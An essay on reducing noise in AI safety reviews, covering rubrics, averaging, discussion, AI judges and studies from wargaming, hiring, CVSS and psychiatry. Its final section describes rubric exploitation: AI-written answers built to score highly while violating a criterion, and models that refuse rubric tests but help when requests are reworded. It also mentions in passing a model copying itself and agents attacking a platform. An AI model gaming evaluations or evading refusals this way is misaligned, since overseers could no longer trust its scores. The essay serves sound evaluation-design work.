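Kahneman said an essential purpose of the protocol was "to delay intuition", the NZ Herald reports. An early impression affects which evidence people look for and how they score it, much as liking a model overall can affect its scores for both risk and usefulness. Reviewers who wait until they have finished scoring can base their overall impression on all the scores.

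Kahneman's own experience supports using intuition at the end. In the 1950s he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews with recruits so that interviewers scored six traits one by one, then closed their eyes and gave an overall rating. That rating predicted a soldier's performance about as well as the six scores together. But the interviewers were judging people, and the army later found out how the recruits performed. Safety reviewers rarely get that kind of feedback, so their intuition may be worse.

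The panel should also calculate the weighted sum and record it beside the final verdict. If the two disagree, members should write down what the sum left out. They can add a reason such as "the model tried to copy itself" to the rubric as a new row, but a reason such as "it felt riskier than −1" suggests that they are judging by overall impression again.

### The wargaming experiment

Like a safety reviewer, a wargame umpire has no correct answer to check against when deciding what each move achieves. Umpires in the Prussian games of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many relied on their own judgement because the rules were too slow. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, used a modern game to measure how much an umpire's freedom affects consistency.

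In this game, a player proposes an action and states its chance of success. The umpire converts that chance into a target number and may add a bonus or penalty to the roll. The action succeeds if the adjusted roll of a 20-sided die reaches the target. Epstein took 378 scripted actions from nine games about the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He kept every action and die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

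| Method in the game | Who sets the target | Equivalent in a review |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | The rulebook | A fixed formula |
| Semi-Rigid | An AI judge, adjusting the rulebook's target and giving reasons | A rubric score that the reviewer may adjust |
| Free | An AI judge, without the rulebook | A holistic verdict |
| Panel | Four AI judges, each ruling freely, with the median deciding | Several holistic verdicts combined |

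For example, one player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein then had the AI judges rule on the same actions again, which measures their occasion noise.

| Outcomes that changed when the same judge ruled again | Adjusting the rulebook | Judging freely |
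|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Both judges had the same information under either method. Opus 5 was less consistent in all nine games when it judged freely, and Gemini was less consistent in six and tied in three. Copying the rulebook's target does not fully explain the judges' consistency, because Opus 5 kept the target in only 16% of its rulings, compared with 93% for Gemini, and was still more consistent. Opus 5 seems to have adjusted the target in much the same way each time.

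Using a different judge mattered less than one might expect. When judges ruled freely, replacing Opus 5 with Gemini changed 17.5% of outcomes, but Epstein estimates that two runs of equally good, interchangeable judges would have differed on 14.7%. Nine games are too few to confirm that the extra three points or so reflect a real difference between the judges.

The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of passes rose by only 8, from 271 to 279. The panel must have turned 24 failures into passes and 16 passes into failures. Comparing only the totals would make the panel and the rulebook seem to agree almost completely.

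The changes mattered most for conclusions that rested on few rulings. The game's designers had published a finding about AI agents resuming their predecessors' work, which depended on 15 of the 378 rulings. The frequency of this pattern changed each time a judge repeated the rulings. A finding that depended on 190 rulings changed in only one of the four repeat runs, and there in just one of nine games. A veto on biological misuse is as vulnerable to such changes as the first finding, because a single score decides the verdict.

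The experiment has serious limits. All the judges were AI systems, so it doesn't show how people would behave. It covered only one exercise, with nine games and many repeated actions. The judges ruled again six weeks later, and their developers may have updated them in between. Epstein, the sole author, founded the consultancy that made the game and could profit from wider use of its methods. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

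Most importantly, nobody knows which rulings were right. Some extra consistency was certain, because a judge that starts from a fixed number has less room to vary. The rulebook's number also came partly from the player's claim about the chance of success. Similarly, a rubric that started from a developer's estimate of its own model's risk might make reviewers more consistent while pulling them all towards an estimate that was too low.

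Epstein acknowledges that no one has yet tested whether the result from a game also holds for grading with a rubric. For now, the result is a modest reason to let reviewers adjust a rubric score rather than start without one.

### What averaging can and can't remove

When reviewers err independently, some score too high and others too low, so averaging their scores partly cancels the errors. The standard deviation of an average of *k* independent scores is the standard deviation of one score divided by √*k*. If an unaided reviewer has a 0.7 chance of noticing each attribute, their sum for Model Q has a standard deviation of 2.55. The average of four such reviewers' sums has a standard deviation of 2.55 / √4, or about 1.28.

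That is close to the 1.21 for a single reviewer with a 0.95 chance of noticing each attribute, but the verdicts are much less consistent.

| | Standard deviation | "Restrict" | Two verdicts match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer at 0.7 | 2.55 | 56.7% | 44.9% |
| Average of four reviewers at 0.7 | 1.28 | 67.4% | 52.6% |
| One reviewer at 0.95 | 1.21 | 86.9% | 77.0% |

The attentive reviewer usually notices all the evidence and gets exactly −1. The average of the four unaided reviewers varies around −0.7 and is often above zero, which gives the wrong verdict. It would take nearly forty unaided reviewers for the average to give "restrict" 95% of the time. When a model's correct score is this close to zero, helping reviewers notice the evidence improves the verdict more than adding reviewers does.

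Averaging reviewers' scores doesn't remove the errors they share. Suppose a model's benefits are worth 6 points in total and its risks 7, so the correct score is −1. If the file opens with the benefits, reviewers might notice each benefit with probability 0.9 but each risk with probability 0.7. Their scores would then average 5.4 − 4.9, or +0.5, and adding reviewers would make the wrong verdict more certain.

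Errors can also be partly shared. If the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *r*, the variance of the average is

variance of one score × (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

If reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four reviewers' scores reduces the standard deviation from 2.55 to only 2.02, and adding more reviewers cannot reduce it below 1.80. This is a reason to choose reviewers with different training and employers, and to show them the evidence in different orders.

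The organiser can use the median, the middle score, instead of the average. Epstein cites a wargaming manual that recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty because a single extreme score affects it less. But in a safety review, the extreme score may come from the only person who noticed something. If three reviewers score cyber misuse 0 and the fourth gives it a 3, the median is 0. The organiser should find out what the fourth reviewer saw before accepting that result.

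The order of the steps also matters. If three reviewers give biological misuse 3, 3 and 1, two of them would veto the model. But if the organiser averages their scores before applying the rule, the result is 2.33 and there is no veto. Epstein's panel had the same problem: in 307 of 378 cases, taking the median of the judges' targets and of their adjustments separately gave a different ruling from taking the median of their overall odds. A panel should usually work out each reviewer's own result before combining the results.

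### Discussing after scoring

If reviewers discuss a model before they score it, the first or most senior speaker can sway everyone's scores in the same direction. The reviewers' errors are then correlated, so averaging the scores removes less of the error.

Unlike averaging, discussion lets reviewers tell each other what they missed. If four reviewers each notice an attribute with probability 0.7, the chance that all four overlook it is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. Together they notice all six of Model Q's attributes 95% of the time. If they share everything they noticed and then add it up, they say "restrict" in 97.6% of reviews, compared with 67.4% if they only average their scores.

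Since the 1980s, psychologists have found that groups spend much of their time discussing facts everyone already knows and often never mention what only one member knows. The organiser can reduce this problem by going through the attributes one at a time and asking each person for the evidence behind their score.

The best order is therefore the one Ewen and colleagues used, in which reviewers score privately, then discuss and revise their scores. Discussion can correct a mistake, as when a reviewer moves from 0 to 3 after hearing about a test they had missed, but a reviewer who changes a score without giving a reason may just have given in to the others.

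### AI judges as panel members

AI judges cost little, so an organiser can easily add several to a panel. But they may not be independent, and the choice of judge can have a large effect on the result.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested four chatbots in July by deleting half of the last message in 50 medical conversations. It checked whether each chatbot recognised that it lacked information or gave a confident answer anyway. The same four models then judged all the answers. The choice of judge changed a chatbot's pass rate by up to about 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own answers, while Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 64% of them.

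GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other chatbots. After accounting for this leniency, Afrasyab estimates that it favoured its own answers by about 0.10, though 50 conversations are too few to be sure. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it ranked itself second of four. With all four judges it came third, and removing any one judge did not change the ranking. A panel with judges from several developers was therefore more stable than a model judging itself.

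The panel was still too lenient. On a sample of 50 answers, the four judges passed between 66% and 84%, while two independent clinicians passed 52% and 70%. When all four judges passed an answer, the stricter clinician agreed only 74% of the time.

Agreement with that clinician also depended on how the votes were combined. Cohen's kappa was 0.30 when an answer passed with two of the four votes and 0.56 when it needed all four, but Grok 4.3 alone reached 0.55. The sample is too small to rank the rules, and agreement with the more lenient clinician differed little between them. Some of the shortened messages could also still be answered safely. It is clearer that the judges were all lenient, and adding a fifth lenient judge wouldn't correct that.

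AI judges can also disagree about what the question means. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) tested six AI judges on six yes-or-no criteria, including whether a chatbot's response was safe, helpful or a refusal. One group of requests to the chatbot involved violence and other obvious harms, and the other involved automated decisions about people and advice in regulated fields such as finance.

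| Krippendorff's alpha between judges, English responses | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Warnings | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Safety | −0.04 | 0.60 |

For safety in regulated advice, the judges gave the same answer 74% of the time, but their agreement as measured by alpha was no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these responses unsafe because it applied the standard that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice at all. Other judges called nearly all of them safe. Averaging those verdicts would produce a score halfway between two standards that reflects neither. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that adding judges doesn't guarantee reliability. Their judges were mostly small or older models, so newer ones may agree more. The study also had no correct answers to compare the verdicts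 with.

An organiser who uses AI judges should exclude each one from judging its own developer's models and check the panel against some human verdicts. The organiser also shouldn't rely on the judges' own reports of uncertainty. Epstein's four judges could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and their reported confidence never fell below 0.56.

### When to publish the spread

Suppose four reviewers each give Model Q a sum of −1, and another four give it sums of +2, +2, −4 and −4. Both panels average −1, so the verdict is "restrict" in both cases. A decision-maker who sees only the average can't tell that half of the second panel would release the model.

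The organiser should give the decision-maker the range of scores when they fall on both sides of the cutoff, or when only one reviewer would veto. The range after discussion is the most useful, together with each side's reasons, because reviewers have by then corrected for anything they forgot. The report should also include the range from before discussion, to show how noisy the process is. If reviewers might face pressure from a developer or an employer, the organiser can publish the scores without names.

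A narrow spread of scores doesn't prove that a verdict is secure, because judges who share an error agree with each other. Epstein expected his panel to depart from the rulebook most often when its members disagreed widely, but it changed outcomes almost as often when their estimates were close together (9.1%) as when they were far apart (10.5%).

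## Testing whether a rubric has made verdicts more consistent

An organiser who introduces a rubric should check that it makes verdicts more consistent. This requires comparing reviewers who use the rubric with similar reviewers who judge the same files without it. High agreement among the reviewers who use the rubric isn't enough, because they might have agreed just as well without it.

### A test with two groups

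Suppose an organiser has 14 reviewers and 24 files that nobody consulted while writing the rubric. In the first round, all the reviewers judge 12 of the files holistically, each working alone and giving a verdict and a risk score from 0 to 10. The organiser then randomly splits the reviewers into two groups of seven. One group gets the rubric and spends an hour practising with it on sample files, while the other spends an hour discussing the same files without it. In the second round, everyone judges the remaining 12 files. A month later, everyone judges four of those files again, disguised, so that the organiser can measure occasion noise in both groups.

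Drawing lots matters because reviewers who volunteer to use a rubric may be more careful than the rest. The first round matters because, with only seven people in each group, one group may agree more than the other by chance. Here are some invented results.

| Pairs of reviewers with matching verdicts | First round | Second round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric group | 58% | 77% | +19 points |
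| Group without the rubric | 60% | 72% | +12 points |

The best estimate of the rubric's effect is the difference between the two changes, which is 7 points. The other 12 points may have come from practice, the hour of discussion, or easier files in the second round.

An organiser with only a rubric group would have seen only the first row of the table and credited the rubric with all 19 points. If an organisation introduces a rubric after an unusually bad disagreement, the next review will probably go better anyway. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes a test with only a rubric group. Eight people used the rubric to rate security threats to a system for payments by AI agents, to see whether their severity levels would match one earlier rater's. The test can't show how closely they would have matched without the rubric.

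To check whether the 7-point difference could be luck, the organiser can recalculate it for every way of dividing the fourteen reviewers into two groups of seven. There are 3,432 ways, and if many of them give a difference of 7 points or more, the result is weak evidence that the rubric helped. With only six reviewers, there are 20 ways to form two groups of three, so even the most favourable result would occur by luck at least one time in 20.

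The organiser should also compare the groups' ICCs, because a rubric that pushed nearly every score to 5 would shrink the spread without helping reviewers tell the models apart. In that case the ICC would stay low. If there are enough reviewers, the organiser could give a third group only the list of attributes, without the anchors. If that group improves as much as the rubric group, the reviewers had mainly been overlooking attributes, and the anchors add little.

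### Testing accuracy too

A rubric can make scores more consistent but less accurate. Suppose a panel's scores have a noise² of 2.67 and no bias, so their mean squared error is 2.67. A new rubric cuts noise² to 1.00 but has no row for one important danger, so everyone scores the models 1.5 points too low. The mean squared error is now 1.5² + 1.00, or 3.25.

To measure accuracy, the organiser needs files with known answers. Specialists can write a file for an invented model and plant a serious danger in its test results. The organiser then counts how many reviewers in each group restrict the model. The answers to some narrower questions become known later, such as whether outside researchers broke a real model's safeguards within three months of release. The organiser can give reviewers files from before the release and check whether they predict what happened, as long as they don't recognise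 the model. Neither kind of file can test the whole verdict, because neither comes with a known answer for how much risk a model's usefulness justifies.

### Evidence from job interviews and student marking

Psychologists who study hiring have compared structured and unstructured judgement for decades. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on set scales. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful and forms an overall impression. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates that structured interview ratings correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured interviews.

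Part of the advantage seems to come from consistency. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 111 measurements of agreement between interviewers, Conway, Jako and Goodman calculated how well interviews could predict performance at best, given how unreliable the ratings were. The maximum was 0.67 for highly structured interviews and 0.34 for unstructured ones.

A rubric will probably bring safety reviewers a smaller gain. Structured interviews standardise the questions as well as the scoring, so interviewers get comparable evidence about each candidate. Reviewers who read the same file already have the same evidence. These meta-analyses also mostly compare different studies, and employers that structure their interviews may differ in other ways from those that don't.

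For student marking, the usual starting point is *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (Jonsson and Svingby, 2007), a review of 75 studies that doesn't combine their results into a single effect size. Jonsson and Svingby concluded that rubrics can make marking more reliable, especially when markers score each quality separately, when the rubric is specific to the task, and when markers also get examples or training. They also concluded that a rubric doesn't by itself make marks valid measures of the ability being tested.

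*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared AI markers' scores with people's and found that, across all the tasks, separate scores had no consistent advantage over a single overall score. The outcome depended on how complicated the criteria were and on how the researchers combined the scores. On one essay task with complicated marking instructions, a single overall score had a rank correlation of 0.437 with the human scores. Four of five versions with separate scores did slightly better, reaching 0.464 at most.

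### Three psychiatrists with the same rubric

Experts may still disagree widely after training on a detailed rubric. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental-health problems. The rubric described scores from 1 to 5 for each of eight criteria, including severity of potential harm, empathy, and boundaries, which covers how clearly the chatbot explains its limits. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales and comparing practice ratings, then rated every answer alone, without knowing which model had written it.

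The ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings ranged from 0.087 for boundaries to 0.295 for active listening. For the average of all three psychiatrists' ratings, it ranged from 0.223 to 0.556.

Interviews afterwards helped to explain the disagreement. When scoring boundaries, one psychiatrist gave a high score only if the chatbot said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, so this psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a score of 2. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and gave an average score of 3.8. The psychiatrists also had different priorities more generally. One looked first for direct harm, another asked whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and the third considered the user's cultural background.

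Jafari and colleagues argue that more training wouldn't resolve such differences, and that an average of the three scores represents nobody's view. When they later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, opinion on safety, empathy and correctness again split almost evenly, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*.

A better rubric might still have helped with boundaries. An organiser could replace that row with two questions: does the answer state that it comes from an AI, and does it direct the user to professional help? The psychiatrists would probably agree on both facts. They would still disagree about which matters more, but the decision-maker could see that this was the source of their disagreement.

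The wider claim that the disagreement reflects settled clinical principles is less certain. Each psychiatrist rated each answer once, so the study can't separate settled differences from occasion noise. Jafari and colleagues also picked psychiatrists with different specialisms and outlooks, which probably increased disagreement. The scoring of the two rows on harm is also unclear, because the paper first describes 5 as the best score on every row but later treats high scores on those two as meaning more harm. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries gave the highest scores for harm, which fits a generally strict outlook only if high scores mean more harm. If 5 is the best score, that psychiatrist was the most lenient about harm.

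The study had no group without a rubric either, so the low ICCs don't show that the rubric failed. The psychiatrists might have agreed even less without it.

### Security scores nine months later

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a rubric for rating the severity of software flaws. Many companies use it to decide which flaws to fix first. In version 3.1, users choose values for eight metrics, such as whether an attack requires the victim to do something. A fixed formula turns these values into a score from 0 to 10 and a severity level from "none" to "critical".

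Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users each rate four flaws. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, along with two that were new to them.

| Flaw | Same severity level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code stored on a website | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server giving away details about itself | 21 | 5 | 6 |
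| Flaw in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Missing protection for a cookie | 12 | 8 | 7 |

The paper's headline figure is that 68% of these users changed at least one severity rating the second time. Each user had two chances to change a rating, however, and only 51 of the 118 ratings (43%) changed. Of those, 27 went up and 24 went down, which looks more like occasion noise than a general change of opinion. Some changes may have been small, since a score of 6.9 counts as "medium" and 7.0 as "high". Wunder and colleagues had also chosen the website and Acrobat flaws for the second survey because users had disagreed about them more than about similar flaws.

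The formula is fixed, so every change came from the values that users chose. They had the most trouble with a metric called Scope, which records whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." For each of five flaws, about 60% of users said that the effects stayed within the component and 40% said that they went beyond it.

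Experience with CVSS made no detectable difference to how often users chose the officially correct values. Those who consulted the documentation while rating did better, but about 30% of users had never read it. Most used an online calculator that shows only short explanations. An organiser should therefore print the full anchors on the scoring form, so that reviewers see them while rating.

FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, published version 4.0 in November 2023. The new version removed the Scope metric, and users now rate damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. It also distinguishes attacks in which the victim only has to visit a page from those that require a more deliberate action, a distinction that had divided users of version 3.1. These changes target the right problems, but showing that they made scores more consistent would take another study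 with repeated ratings.

Some later research on CVSS is more encouraging. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared it with three other scoring systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The four systems disagreed about which flaws were most urgent, but CVSS tended to give higher scores to flaws that were later confirmed to have been exploited, so scores can be useful even with a lot of noise. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined how consistently different organisations assign version 3.1 scores to flaws with the same description. The software company Oracle was consistent across many such flaws, while some other organisations had published too few to support a firm conclusion. People within one organisation may find it easier to agree on how to interpret each metric than users across an industry do.

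### Agreement on the wrong thing

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making a rubric clearer makes scores both more consistent and more valid. They used five AI judges and rubrics from three existing datasets. An AI editor rewrote 23 clauses on which the judges had disagreed most. As a control, the editor also rewrote 23 other clauses chosen at random, because almost any edit that adds examples or context can raise agreement.

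The targeted edits made the judges more consistent when they scored news summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 with the original rubric, 0.65 after the targeted edits and 0.57 after the random ones. The judges' agreement with human experts didn't detectably change, and if anything was slightly lower after the targeted edits than after the random ones. On the other two datasets, neither the judges' agreement with each other nor their agreement with experts clearly improved.

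A shared scoring form can produce agreement almost by itself. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), AI judges that each devised their own criteria hardly agreed. Giving them the same dimensions to score raised agreement the most, and sharing a fully detailed rubric added little on average. The paper calls most of the reported agreement between AI judges a "Shared Illusion". That label may be too strong, since people also need common criteria before they can compare opinions, but the finding is a good reason not to treat agreement as proof that the judges are right.

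In the two-group test, this failure appears when reviewers in the rubric group agree with each other more than those in the other group but do no better on the files with known answers. The organiser should then look at the files where the rubric group agreed on a wrong answer and find the rubric row that caused it. Extra training on the same anchors would probably just lead reviewers to make the same mistake more consistently.

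### Missing attributes

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of chatbot answers, favouring difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, neater or more confident. People wrote a short rubric of yes-or-no questions for each request without seeing the answers. Two people then judged 100 of the pairs, picking the better answer 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

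The AI-written rubrics often left out the most important criteria. Five methods of generating them recovered only 26% to 54% of the items in the human-written rubrics. In one example, a user asked for a program to convert every database query from one language to another, which isn't feasible. The human-written rubric checked whether the answer said so, but the AI-written one checked for particular programming tools, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

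The two people never judged the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear whether the AI-written rubrics helped them a little or made their judgments worse. Zhang and colleagues compared AI judges with and without rubrics.

| Correct choices by AI judges | No rubric | Judge's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
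| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

These judges gained only two or three points from their own rubrics but at least 25 from the human-written ones. The gains would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had selected pairs that mislead an unaided judge. Longer rubrics helped only if the items were good. Gemini 3 Flash was right 75.4% of the time with two human-written items and 85.3% with eight, but it stayed at about 57% no matter how many AI-written rubrics the researchers generated.

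A rubric may be missing an attribute if the group using it overlooks a planted danger that some of the other group notice, or if several reviewers write the same concern in the form's open row. The organiser can fix this by adding a row. Two people should also draft the list of attributes independently, as the rubric writers did in RubricBench. A senior reviewer there merged the two drafts and kept only the items on which they agreed. This is risky for a safety rubric, because an item that only one person thought of may be the danger everyone else has missed. The organiser should try such items on a few files before dropping them.

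### Scores adjusted to fit a verdict

Reviewers can also decide on a verdict first and then choose scores that produce it. One of the CVSS users admitted to this. They thought a minor flaw deserved a "low" rating, so they arbitrarily recorded that an attacker would need physical access to the machine. Anyone who reads such a form will wrongly assume that the reviewer based the verdict on the scores.

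If many reviewers do this, their totals will cluster just to one side of the cutoff, much as exam marks do when examiners lift near-failures to a pass. Scores in different rows may also rise and fall together. In the psychiatrists' study, scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.914, which suggests that the raters hardly separated the two. A high correlation doesn't prove this, though, since some attributes really do go together.

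To test whether early verdicts influence the scores, the organiser can ask a random half of the rubric group to write down a holistic verdict before scoring any rows. If totals match the final verdicts more closely in that half than in the other, the early verdicts are probably influencing the scores.

Reviewers find it harder to steer their scores toward a particular total when they can't see it. In *Beyond the Mandate*, raters filled in 21 items for each threat, and the researchers worked out the scores and severity levels afterwards. An organiser can do the same by keeping the formula and the running total off the form. Experienced reviewers may still guess roughly where the total will fall, so it still helps to have them cite evidence before giving each score.

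### Developers who optimise for the rubric

A developer who knows what a rubric rewards can train a model to score well on it without making it safer. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, measured how easily someone could exploit rubrics for chatbot answers that came from several automatic methods, including their own. For each criterion, one AI system wrote answers designed to score highly while violating the criterion's purpose. An attempt succeeded if an AI judge gave the answer at least 7 out of 10 and another AI system, which didn't know the score, confirmed the violation.

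| Method that produced the rubric | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 52% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 30% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46% |
| PReMISE, after repair | 0.52 | 36% |

Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how well a rubric resisted exploitation. It was nearly the same with the AgentEval and Inverse CAI rubrics, but the Inverse CAI rubrics were much easier to exploit. The Auto-Rubric rubrics had the lowest agreement and the fewest successful exploits. The exploit rates are approximate, because a majority of human annotators agreed with about 73% of the confirmed violations they checked.

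Before repair, the PReMISE rubrics were easier to exploit than some vaguer ones, and Roy and colleagues think this is because specific criteria give an attacker a precise target. The repairs kept the criteria specific but added rules, such as a list of things that must not earn points or a maximum score for answers that fail a basic requirement. The rate of successful exploits fell by about ten percentage points, with hardly any loss of agreement. When the researchers allowed agreement to fall further, to 0.49, it dropped to 30%.

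In a safety review, the warning sign is that a new model beats its predecessor on the rubric's tests but does no better on unannounced tests of the same ability. For example, it might refuse every request in the rubric's cyber tests but help when the tester rewords them. The organiser can cap the model's score whenever rewording gets past a refusal, keep some test tasks private and replace them regularly. Roy and colleagues designed their repairs for rubrics based on people's preferences and exclude fixed safety requirements. An organiser who uses these repairs in a safety review should therefore repeat the two-group test on the revised rubric.
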